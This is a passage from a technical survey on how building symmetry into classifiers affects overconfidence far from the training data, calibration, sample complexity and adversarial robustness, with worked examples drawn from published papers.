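Tying the weights doesn't help either, because a ReLU network with tied weights is still a ReLU network. For example, |x₂| equals ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂), so a small ReLU network can compute the logit 5x₁ + 5|x₂|. This logit is invariant to flipping the sign of the second coordinate and fits both points in the two-point example, but it equals 50 at (0, 10).

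Averaging over all rotations gives a curved function, but it usually still grows without limit. In the plane, the average of ReLU(w·x) over all rotations is ‖w‖·‖x‖/π, which grows at the same rate in every direction.

### A Bayesian last layer

One way to limit the confidence is to average over weight settings that disagree far from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that for two classes it is enough to do this in the last layer. They keep the trained features φ(x), which are the inputs to the last layer, and give the last layer's weights a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit then has mean μ·φ and variance φᵀΣφ. By a standard approximation, the averaged probability is σ(z), where

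z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8)·φᵀΣφ).

Far out along a ray, the features grow in proportion to the distance. The top and bottom of the fraction then grow at the same rate, so z levels off. The limiting confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min)),

where λ_min is the smallest variance that Σ gives the weights in any direction.

This limit is below 1 but can be very close to it. With one feature and a mean weight of 5, a standard deviation of 5 gives a limit of 83%, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 99.97%. Kristiadi and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which gives Σ = (I/σ₀² + H)⁻¹, where σ₀² is the prior variance and H is the curvature of the training loss. Each training example adds to H, so more data make Σ smaller and move the limit closer to 1, other things being equal.

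A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on valid images. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the variance to keep confidence high on held-out images and low on noise. They tested the method on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, using noise images multiplied by 100 as the far-away inputs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The table shows average confidence.

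| Dataset | Test images, ordinary | Test images, Bayesian | Far noise, ordinary | Far noise, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

The method brings confidence on far-away noise close to 50% on three of the four datasets. In the approximation, z has the same sign as the mean logit, so the predicted classes stay the same. But average confidence on valid images falls by 19 to 28 percentage points. If "confident" means above 90%, as in the example for Gal and Smith's theorem, this is a substantial loss of coverage.

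The theorem covers only two classes. In tests with all the classes, using noise multiplied by 2,000 as input, the last-layer method reduced average confidence to 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and 5.9% on CIFAR-100, but on MNIST confidence stayed at 99.9%. A Laplace approximation for all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, still far above the ideal of 10%.

A Bayesian last layer is easy to combine with a symmetry. If the features φ are invariant, every setting of the last layer's weights gives an invariant classifier, so the average of these classifiers is invariant too.

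### A variance that grows with the cube of distance

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* keeps the confidence from levelling off above 50% by making the standard deviation of each logit grow faster than its mean. It adds to each logit a random function with mean zero, built from infinitely many ReLU units that switch on at evenly spaced distances from the origin. More of these units are active for inputs farther from the origin. For an input x with one coordinate, the added variance is s²|x|³/3, where s² sets the scale. For an input with several coordinates, the added variance is the average of this expression over the coordinates.

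The mean logit still grows in proportion to distance, but the logit's standard deviation now grows as distance to the power 1.5. The ratio of mean to standard deviation therefore falls towards zero, and with C classes the confidence tends to 1/C. The proof covers any number of classes and uses approximations like the one above.

Confidence can fall very slowly. Suppose the mean logit is 5x, s² is 1 and there is no other uncertainty. The confidence is 99.1% at x = 1, 98.7% at x = 10, 80% at x = 100 and 53% at x = 10,000. A larger s² makes confidence fall faster but also reduces it near the data. To lower confidence at moderate distances, the paper also adds the variance in the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training data than it does in pixel space. Tests with scaled-up images from four datasets confirmed that confidence falls to the ideal value.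 The method was much better at recognising ordinary unfamiliar images on MNIST, but the gain was very small on CIFAR-10 unless noise images were also used for tuning.

The added variance in pixel space doesn't break a mirror symmetry. It depends only on the average of |xᵢ|³ over the pixels, which stays the same when a reflection or a quarter turn rearranges them.

### Do photographs get this far out?

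Pixel values are bounded, so an image can't move outward forever. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) argues that this makes low-dimensional examples misleading. In the plane, the obvious way to make an unfamiliar input is to magnify a familiar one, and the network has hardly any features to extract. In published tests on images, however, ordinary softmax confidence is higher for the familiar image in 75% to 99% of random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image.

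Their explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, or has them in unusual combinations. The feature vector φ is then shorter and points less directly towards any class. If the weight vectors of the K classes have length 1 and are evenly spread, the confidence is roughly

1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−‖φ‖·(1/(K − 1) + cos θ))),

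where θ is the angle between φ and the nearest class's weight vector. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 that points straight at a class gives 99.99% confidence. Halving both the length and the cosine reduces this to 70%.

Pearce and colleagues tested the filter on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels. They sampled 2²⁷ random patterns, about 134 million. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but had features that resembled digits. However, the sample covers only about one in 2⁵⁴ of the possible patterns, and a random search can easily miss rare errors, as it did on the two concentric spheres.

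An attack finds such errors without leaving the valid range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues took smoothed noise images and changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible. They also tried two remedies, which train the network to give every class equal probability either on noise images or on noise that an attack has altered during training. The table shows average confidence.

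| Training set | Noise, ordinary network | Altered noise, ordinary network | Altered noise, trained on noise | Altered noise, trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3% | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 72.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

On MNIST, the ordinary network has fairly low confidence on typical noise, as the filter explanation predicts, but an attacker can still raise that confidence to 100%. Training on altered noise solves this problem in the image range with almost no change in test error. It can't prevent high confidence at very large distances, because the trained network is still a ReLU network. It raises the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but leaves it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

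Pearce and colleagues also measured why softmax confidence does not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images. In networks trained from scratch, confidence was higher for the familiar image in 88.4% of familiar-unfamiliar pairs. They attribute 4.2 points of the shortfall to confidence that rises outside the training data and to overlap between the training classes, and the other 7.4 points to familiar and unfamiliar images that have similar features in the last layer. Built-in invariance creates such overlaps by design, because it gives every input on an orbit the same features. This does no harm if the whole orbit should have the same label, but a wrong symmetry hides differences that the classifier needs.

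### Kernels that follow the orbits

RBF networks behave in the opposite way to ReLU networks far from the data, and averaging preserves this too. For an RBF network with K classes whose units respond as exp(−γr²) at distance r from their stored points, Hein and colleagues prove that every class has a probability within ε of 1/K if the nearest stored point is at least r away, where

r² = (1/γ)·ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

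Here A is the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients. For example, if there are two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, both probabilities are between 40% and 60% at any input more than 2.0 from every stored point.

Averaging this network over a finite group of rotations and reflections replaces each stored point with all its transformed copies, each with an equal share of the original coefficient. The total A stays the same, so the proof still works if r is now the distance up to symmetry. For a group of n transformations, the coefficients may have to be up to n times larger to keep the same confidence on the data. With n = 8, this raises the required distance in the example only from 2.0 to 2.5.

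A Gaussian process can have the same property. If k is an RBF kernel, averaging each random function over the group gives the kernel

k_G(x, x′) = [k(x, g₁x′) + … + k(x, g_n x′)]/n.

The logits at an input and its transformed copy are then perfectly correlated, so a label for one also determines the prediction for the other. Far from all training points and their transformed copies, the correlation with the training points falls to zero and the model returns to its prior. The Gaussian process on the radius behaved this way for all rotations.

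In a small example, the symmetry flips the sign of the second coordinate, and the two training points are (1, 2) with label A and (−1, 2) with label B. The kernel has length scale 1 and is rescaled so that every logit has a prior standard deviation of 5. We assume training fixes the two logits at 5 and −5. The table compares this model's probability of A with the probability given by the invariant linear score 5x₁.

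| Input | Invariant linear score | Ordinary Gaussian process | Invariant Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), training point | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| (1, −2), its flipped copy | 99.3% | 50% | 99.3% |
| (1, −2.5), near the copy | 99.3% | 50% | 92% |
| (10, 2), far from both orbits | almost 100% | 50% | 50% |

Only the invariant Gaussian process is both confident at the flipped copy and uncertain far away. It works well here because the flip relates the test points to the training points exactly. For photographs of different cats, the kernel also needs a suitable measure of the distance that remains after accounting for symmetry.

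### Learning the symmetry from the data

An engineer who isn't sure whether a symmetry holds can use the data to decide, but the training loss is a poor guide because a flexible model can often fit the labels with or without the symmetry. *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (2018) argues for using the marginal likelihood instead, which is the probability that a model gives to all the training labels before being fitted to any of them, averaged over its prior.

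Suppose ten training pictures are rotated copies of one another, all with the same label, and there is no label noise. A model that treats the pictures as unrelated gives these labels a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An invariant model gives them a probability of 1/2, because the first label determines the other nine. The marginal likelihood therefore favours the invariant model by a factor of 512, although both models can fit the labels perfectly. If one picture had a different label, the invariant model would give the labels a probability of zero.

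The marginal likelihood is usually hard to compute, so the 2018 paper, which builds adjustable invariances into the kernel of a Gaussian process, derives a practical lower bound to maximise instead. The bound can bias the choice of invariance, but the bias is smaller when the approximation uses more reference inputs. *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (2021) and *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) apply the idea to neural networks.

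The data can support a symmetry only if imposing it changes the model's predictions for those data. In the original two-point example, the second weight doesn't affect these predictions, so a linear model that allows this weight and one that sets it to zero have the same marginal likelihood. The engineer therefore can't use the data to choose between them, even though the choice determines the confidence at (0, 10).

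### Calibration under a right or wrong symmetry

Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, study how a symmetry affects calibration on ordinary inputs. For classifiers, they use the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If half of a model's predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the ECE is 5%.

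They call a symmetry correct at an input if the transformed input is valid and has the same label, incorrect if the transformed input is valid but has a different label, and extrinsic if the transformed input never occurs in the data.

An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label, so an incorrect symmetry forces it to make errors. The "total dissent" of an orbit is the probability of drawing an input from that orbit whose label differs from the orbit's most common one. The classifier's error rate is at least the sum of the total dissents over all orbits. For example, if a 6 and the 9 it becomes after a half turn are equally common, a classifier invariant to half turns gets half of them wrong.

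Berman and colleagues use this to bound the ECE. Without any symmetry, it is at most ½ plus the average distance of the confidence from ½. If the symmetry is partly incorrect at every confidence level, they can subtract d·q from this bound, where d is the smallest nonzero dissent of any orbit and q is the share of predictions at confidence levels with at least 50% accuracy.

In one example, mirror symmetry forces an error rate of 50% on the left half of a circle of points and 10% on the right. If the model's confidence differs between the halves, the ECE is at most 90%. If the confidence is the same everywhere, the overall error rate is at least 30% and the ECE is at most 70%.

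These upper bounds get smaller as the symmetry gets worse, because a model that has to make errors can't be extremely underconfident, so a smaller bound doesn't imply better calibration. For a correct symmetry, the dissent is zero and the bound is the same as it would be without any symmetry.

The lower bound is also weak. If an invariant classifier's accuracy is at least m at every confidence level, it must be underconfident whenever its confidence is below m. In an example with 24 orderings of four items, the resulting lower bound on ECE is only 0.1%. For a softmax classifier with K classes, the bound is always zero, because the confidence of the predicted class is never below 1/K and m is at most 1/K. This limit on m holds because m is the accuracy of always choosing the rarest label on each orbit.

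This weakness arises because an incorrect symmetry forces errors but not miscalibration. The half-turn classifier can give 6 and 9 a probability of 50% each and still be perfectly calibrated. It would then model the ambiguity caused by its wrong assumption as label noise.

### What the calibration experiments found

In practice, an incorrect symmetry can still make calibration much worse. Berman and colleagues trained classifiers on points in three-dimensional spirals and varied how often a vertical shift left the label unchanged. When the symmetry was mostly incorrect, the shift-invariant network was less than about 70% accurate and had an ECE of up to 25%. Its accuracy rose and its ECE fell as the symmetry became more correct, while those of a network without the symmetry changed little.

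Rotation is a correct symmetry for photographs of galaxies, because a galaxy's type doesn't depend on its orientation. As the networks became invariant to finer rotations, their accuracy generally rose, especially when the images had little blur, but their ECE went up and down without a clear trend. These tests used images like those in training, so they don't show how the networks behave on inputs far from the training data.

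Berman and colleagues also consider models that predict a number or a vector together with a variance. If the errors are normal with variance s, their average size is √(2s/π). Their measure, GENCE, takes the squared difference between this value and each actual error size, divides it by 2s/π and averages the results. An invariant model's smallest possible error depends on how much the true function varies within each orbit, and this gives an upper bound on GENCE for the best-fitting model. The bound goes to infinity as the predicted variance goes to zero on an orbit where errors are unavoidable.

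GENCE can give a nonzero score to a well-calibrated model. If a model predicts a single number and its errors are exactly normal with the predicted variance, its score is still π/2 − 1, or about 0.57, because individual errors vary around their average size. The paper proves a lower bound for a second version, which compares the variance with the squared error. This version penalises a model that predicts a variance smaller than the error its symmetry forces it to make, but the model can avoid the penalty by predicting a larger variance.

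The half-turn classifier does something similar when it predicts label noise that isn't there. Berman and colleagues call this "aleatoric bleed" and measure it as the squared error in the predicted label noise. In one experiment, a network equivariant to rotations and reflections in space had to turn each arrow x in a plane by 90 degrees. The network can't do this. Reflecting space in any plane that contains x leaves x unchanged, so the reflection must leave the output unchanged too. The output must therefore lie along x, but the target is perpendicular to x. The network predicted arrows of almost zero length with very large variances, although the task has no noise. On a second task, where the target lay along x, it fitted the data well and predicted much less noise.

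The results on molecules were mixed. The experiment compared a network that is invariant to rotations, reflections and shifts with one that isn't, on ten chemical properties that should have no label noise. The invariant network had less bleed on four properties and more on six. The largest difference was on the energy gap between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied orbitals, where the bleed was 3.029 for the invariant network and 0.001 for the other, even though the symmetry was correct.

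## Theory: what invariance gains in high dimensions

On the two concentric spheres, a rotation-invariant quadratic score needs only two training points, while an unconstrained one still had most of its coefficients wrong after a million training points. Few symmetries reduce the data needed by that much. Several theorems give the size of the reduction for simple models, but they concern average error on ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker looks for the worst input nearby.

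### Linear models

Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the saving exactly for linear regression. The inputs have d independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal variance. Each label is θ·x plus noise of variance σ², where the weight vector θ is invariant. An engineer fits weights w to n examples by least squares and then averages them over the group, which gives the projection Pw. Let a be the number of dimensions that P removes. If n is above d + 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error on new inputs by

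σ²·a/(n − d − 1).

Before averaging, the error due to wrong weights is σ²·d/(n − d − 1). Averaging removes a of the d dimensions, and with them a fraction a/d of this error. With d = 500 dimensions and n = 1,000 examples, the error before averaging is about σ². Invariance to every reordering of the coordinates removes 499 dimensions and cuts the error to 0.002σ², while invariance to reflecting one coordinate removes one dimension and lowers the error by only 0.002σ².

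When there are at least as many examples as dimensions, the symmetry helps only because the labels are noisy. Without noise, least squares would already find θ exactly. The symmetry also helps when there are fewer examples than dimensions, even if the labels are perfect.

Fitting an invariant model from the start works better than averaging an ordinary fit afterwards. With k free weights, the same formula gives an error of σ²·k/(n − k − 1), and a model invariant to every reordering has k = 1. With 510 examples in 500 dimensions, the direct fit has an error of 0.002σ², compared with 0.11σ² for averaging afterwards. The ordinary fit is very unstable when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, and averaging removes only part of that instability.

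### Kernels: more data or fewer dimensions

*Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) covers curved functions. It studies networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. When very wide, these networks behave like kernel methods. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere or the corners of a cube in d dimensions, and the target can be any invariant function.

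To learn the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express, an ordinary model with d-dimensional inputs needs many more than d^ℓ examples, while a model that averages each hidden unit over the group needs many more than d^(ℓ−α). Here α measures how rare invariant polynomials are, with about one in d^α polynomials of a given degree having the symmetry. For image shifts in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, α is 1. With a quadratic target on 28 × 28 images, the number of examples needed then falls from the order of 784² ≈ 615,000 to the order of 784. The number of hidden units needed falls by the same factor.

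As in the linear case, the stage at which the symmetry is introduced matters. Mei and colleagues find that averaging the outputs of an ordinary kernel model after training does not significantly improve it. If the symmetry group is finite, training the ordinary model on every transformed copy of the data gives exactly the invariant kernel model.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, keep the dimension fixed and let the amount of data grow. Their inputs lie on a smooth, bounded surface M of any dimension, and the target is invariant and has s derivatives. They prove that the expected squared error of an invariant kernel method falls in proportion to

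(σ²·vol(M/G)/n)^(s/(s + D/2)).

Here M/G is the quotient space, in which each orbit counts as a single point. Its volume is vol(M/G) and its dimension is D. No other method has a faster rate in the worst case.

Invariance to a finite group of transformations divides the volume by the size of the group and leaves D unchanged. This has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group, so with shifts of 28 × 28 images, each image counts as 784 examples.

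A continuous group can also lower D, which equals the dimension of M minus the dimension of the group, plus the dimension of the transformations that leave a typical point fixed. For example, suppose M is the shell of all points in 500 dimensions with a norm between 1 and 1.3. The rotations of this shell form a group of dimension 500 × 499/2 = 124,750. Those that fix a given point rotate only the 499 dimensions perpendicular to it, so they have dimension 499 × 498/2 = 124,251. That leaves D = 500 − 124,750 + 124,251 = 1, and the remaining dimension is the radius.

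The table applies the formula to a target with two derivatives.

| Inputs | Symmetry | D | Exponent | Increase in data that halves the guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 images | none | 784 | 0.005 | 2 × 10^59 times |
| 28 × 28 images | shifts | 784 | 0.005 | 2 × 10^59 times |
| Shell in 500 dimensions | none | 500 | 0.008 | 9 × 10^37 times |
| Shell in 500 dimensions | rotations | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 times |

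Rotation invariance makes a hopeless problem easy. Shift invariance helps much less. It multiplies the data by 784, but with an exponent of 0.005 this lowers the guaranteed error by only 3%. It helps more if the images lie on a surface of much lower dimension. With D = 20, the exponent is 1/6, and the same 784-fold gain cuts the guaranteed error to a third of its value.

The size of the group is a good guide to the gain only in the limit that Tahmasebi and Jegelka study, where the amount of data grows but the dimension stays fixed. Mei and colleagues let both grow together and give an example with infinitely many shifts where the gain is still only a factor of d.

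### From fewer errors to more distant errors

A low squared error guarantees a low classification error rate. If the target is −1 on the inner sphere and +1 on the outer, every misclassified point has a squared error of at least 1, so the share of misclassified points can't exceed the average squared error. A reduction in the data needed for regression therefore carries over to classification.

A low error rate does not guarantee that the remaining errors are far away. In a retitled version of their paper on the spheres, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, prove a limit in the opposite direction. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in d dimensions, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

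Φ⁻¹(p)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The limit holds for every classifier, however someone built or trained it.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size is farthest from everything else. On a sphere, that shape is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a plane. A classifier's errors are therefore as far as possible from typical points when they all lie in one cap.

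In high dimensions even a cap is close to almost everything. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.045 for d = 500, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.104. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about 0.10. (The proof sketch in the paper has an extra factor of √2, but simulations in the paper match the formula without it.)

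To double this distance, the cap must begin 4.65 standard deviations from the equator, which leaves an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, about 6,000 times lower than before. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres came close to the limit.

A fully rotation-invariant classifier avoids this trade-off. The inner sphere is a single orbit, so the classifier gives every point on it the same label. If its accuracy on the sphere is above zero, it therefore makes no errors there.

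A finite group helps much less. Suppose the error rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data, and a classifier without the symmetry has a 1% error rate. A group of eight rotations and reflections would cut this to 0.125%, raising the upper limit on the distance to errors from 0.104 to 0.135. A group of 784 transformations would raise it to 0.188. The actual errors may be much closer than these limits.

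A symmetry can bring errors closer to a typical point even if the error rate stays the same. If x and −x must get the same label, a single cap of errors has to become two opposite caps of half the size. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this reduces the average distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.08.

On real images, the error rate and the distance are less closely linked. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors on MNIST by cutting off the 1% of images that lie farthest out in a direction of high variance. The average distance to this set is 6.6. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. A network could therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate. A hypothetical set cut off in a direction of low variance was only 0.084 away on average, even though it contained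 just 0.01% of the images.

### When robustness needs more data than accuracy

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the data needed for accuracy with the data needed for robustness. In its Gaussian model, the inputs of one class scatter around a vector θ and those of the other around −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each of the d coordinates has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). A single labelled example, used as the weight vector of a linear classifier, is enough for an error rate below 1%.

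If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4, averaging on the order of ε²√d examples gives a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learning method does little better than guessing on attacked inputs.

A case with 10,000 dimensions shows why the extra data are needed. Let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1, let the noise have standard deviation 5, and let ε be 0.25. Training on one example gives weights that are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. New inputs of the first class still score 10,000 on average, with a spread of about 2,600, so the error rate is below 0.01%. But the attacker can lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000 ≈ 10,200, which fools the classifier on about 53% of inputs. The noise in the weights barely affects ordinary inputs, because it points in a random direction,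 but the attacker can exploit all of it. Averaging four examples halves this noise, and the attack then succeeds on about 0.04% of inputs.

A symmetry reduces the noise too. If the engineer knows that θ is mirror symmetric, averaging the single example with its mirror image removes as much noise from the weights as a second example would, and the attack's success rate falls from 53% to about 8%. If any reordering of the coordinates leaves θ unchanged, the engineer can average all 10,000 coordinates, and one example is enough for a robust classifier. In this model, invariance reduces the data needed for robustness. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, because they draw θ at random, with no symmetry to exploit.

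The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, each pixel is either −1 or 1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to −1 or 1 needs no extra data, because a small change can't move a pixel past zero. On MNIST, whose images are mostly black and white, rounding greatly reduced the data needed for robustness.

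Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images, a method called adversarial training. The network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with 87% of ordinary test images. They suggest that the dataset may be too small for an ordinary convolutional network to learn robustness from it.

### Theorems on robustness under a symmetry

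Some recent theorems address robustness directly, but the simplest cover only attacks that use the symmetry itself. *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) proves that applying a symmetry transformation to the inputs does not change the expected loss of a classifier built on invariant features, which follows from the definition of invariance.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) considers arbitrary small changes. Wang, Uddin and colleagues prove that if the transformations preserve lengths, the slope of the score is equally steep at every point of an orbit. They present this as a reason to expect stronger guarantees, but the slope could still be very steep at all of those points. For example, the logit sin(1000‖x‖) is rotation invariant, yet its sign flips whenever the norm changes by about 0.003.

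They also argue that the gradient changes much less along an orbit than away from it. This can't hold in general, because the gradient of the invariant score ‖x‖² changes equally fast in every direction. An invariant score does, however, have zero slope along its orbits. For rotations in 500 dimensions, this makes the slope zero in 499 directions, leaving only the radial one. For photographs, it does so in very few directions. Invariance to small shifts and rotations would make the slope zero in only three of the 784 directions of an MNIST image. A finite group gives no such directions, because its orbits consist of separate points.

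Theorems about the VC dimension give a more useful result. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way, and a set with a higher VC dimension can need more data. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, define a version that counts orbits instead of inputs. If a flexible set of classifiers can label r rotated versions of each of k images in every possible way, its VC dimension on those images is rk, but the version for orbits is only k. They prove that when some invariant classifier in the set makes no errors, this smaller number determines how many examples the best learning method needs, up to logarithmic factors, and that data augmentation can need more.

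Two papers from 2026 extend the ordinary VC theory to attacks. The learner knows which altered versions of each input an attacker may use, and an input counts as an error if the classifier gets any of those versions wrong. Suppose that some classifier in a set of VC dimension v makes no errors in this sense. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proves that on the order of

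(v + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are then enough to reach a robust error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove this independently and extend it to cases where no classifier in the set is perfect. The requirement has the same order as for ordinary accuracy, whatever changes the attacker may make.

Both methods train many classifiers, each to resist the attack on its own random subset of the data, and take a majority vote. A single classifier trained this way can fail no matter how much data it gets, because it may be wrong about some altered version of almost every input. The vote works because different classifiers are wrong about different versions. The drawback is the computation required, since Montasser proves that the number of classifiers may have to grow exponentially with v.

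These theorems apply to any set of classifiers, including invariant ones. In 500 dimensions, quadratic scores have a VC dimension of 125,251, equal to their number of learned parameters, while rotation-invariant quadratic scores have a VC dimension of 2. The invariant set still contains a robust classifier for the concentric spheres, because no change smaller than 0.15 moves a point on them across the boundary at radius 1.15. Rotation invariance therefore reduces the main term in the number of examples sufficient to guarantee robustness by a factor of about 60,000. Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows directly from their theorems.

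The argument holds only if the set of invariant classifiers contains a robust one, which the wrong symmetry can rule out, and if the engineer trains against the attack. It also compares guarantees for the worst possible data. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that a lower VC dimension implies a benefit on some distribution of inputs, but not necessarily on common ones.

These theorems don't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because the theorems cover the worst case. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the general guarantee requires on the order of d examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian model is much easier, requiring only one example for accuracy and about √d for robustness.

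These theorems don't show that reducing the data a classifier needs makes it more robust under ordinary training, which never uses attacked inputs. That is plausible, because a classifier with less noise in its weights gives an attacker less to exploit, as in the Gaussian model. But ordinary training can produce a fragile decision boundary even with plenty of data.

### Is dimension itself to blame?

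Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, tested this with realistic images for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to each class of face photographs or handwritten digits, with each distribution spread along a flat, low-dimensional surface. They drew new images from these mixtures to create 15 two-class tasks in which every image's probability under each class is known. The optimal classifier picks the class under which the image is more probable.

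Richardson and Weiss prove that this classifier is robust if all the distributions have the same spread along their surfaces and the same small amount of noise away from them. As the noise shrinks, almost every image becomes safe against any change smaller than half the shortest distance between the surfaces of the two classes. The number of pixels does not appear in this result.

The optimal classifier is fragile if the variances differ enough. Suppose images of one class hardly vary in some direction, while those of the other vary a lot. A tiny step in that direction makes an image of the first class extremely unlikely for its own class, so the optimal classifier assigns it to the other. This can happen even in two dimensions.

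They adjusted all 15 datasets to make the optimal classifier robust, then trained ordinary models on them. For smile recognition, the table shows the average size of the change that fooled each model, measured as straight-line distance. Changes below 1.5 were almost invisible in the face images.

| Classifier | Average change that fooled it |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 2.23 |
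| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.58 |

The convolutional networks were accurate but fragile on all 15 datasets. High dimension can't fully explain this fragility, because the optimal classifier and the RBF machine worked with the same number of pixels. The pattern was similar on real photographs, although on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes the RBF machine was about 7% less accurate than the network.

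The convolutional networks were less robust here than the RBF machine, although they have some built-in tolerance of shifts and it has none. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this symmetry. A shortage of data doesn't explain the result, since Richardson and Weiss saw no significant improvement in the networks as they raised the number of training images to one million. A symmetry that only multiplied the training data would therefore probably not have helped these networks. To help, it would also have to change which of the many accurate boundaries training finds.

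## Theory: when invariance reduces robustness

An invariant classifier has to separate whole orbits, and two orbits can be much closer together than the training examples that generate them. Building in a symmetry can therefore reduce a classifier's margin, which here means the shortest distance from any training example to an input with a different predicted label.

### The limit set by the distance between orbits

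Given a finite group of length-preserving transformations and two examples x and y from different classes, let D be the smallest distance between x and any transformed version of y. *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (2026) calls D the orbit distance.

Some transformation g brings gy closest to x, at distance D. An invariant classifier that labels y correctly must give gy the same label. The predicted label changes somewhere on the straight line from x to gy, at a point within D/2 of one of the ends. If that point is closer to gy, undoing g brings it equally close to y. The margin therefore can't exceed half the smallest distance between orbits of different classes.

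A classifier that picks the class of the nearest orbit reaches this limit. Moving an input by a distance t changes its distance to each orbit by at most t, so a training example keeps its label until it has moved at least D/2. On the two concentric spheres, this classifier's boundary is at radius 1.15.

Without the symmetry, the limit is half the smallest straight-line distance between examples of different classes. This is never smaller than the limit with the symmetry and can be much larger. For example, a 6 and a 9 may differ in many pixels, but if an engineer wrongly makes the classifier invariant to half turns, D and the margin are both close to zero.

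The higher limit is less useful if the symmetry is correct, because the transformed copies are then valid inputs too. Any classifier that labels them all correctly has some valid input within D/2 of its boundary, so an ordinary classifier can exceed the limit at the training examples only by doing worse at some of their copies.

### One bright pixel against one dark pixel

An invariant classifier can also fall far below the limit. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two training images. Each has a grey background of pixels with value 0 and a single dot, with value 1 in the first image and −1 in the second. The symmetry is circular shifts, which wrap around the edges of the image.

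If both dots are at the same position, a linear classifier can use that pixel alone, which puts its boundary at a distance of 1 from each image. A shift can move any pixel to any position, so a shift-invariant linear classifier has to give every pixel the same weight, and its score depends only on the mean brightness. With d pixels and a weight vector of length 1, every weight is 1/√d, and the two images score 1/√d and −1/√d. The distance from each image to the boundary is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.036 for 28 × 28 pixels. An attacker can get the bright-dot image classified as dark by lowering every pixel by just over 0.0013.

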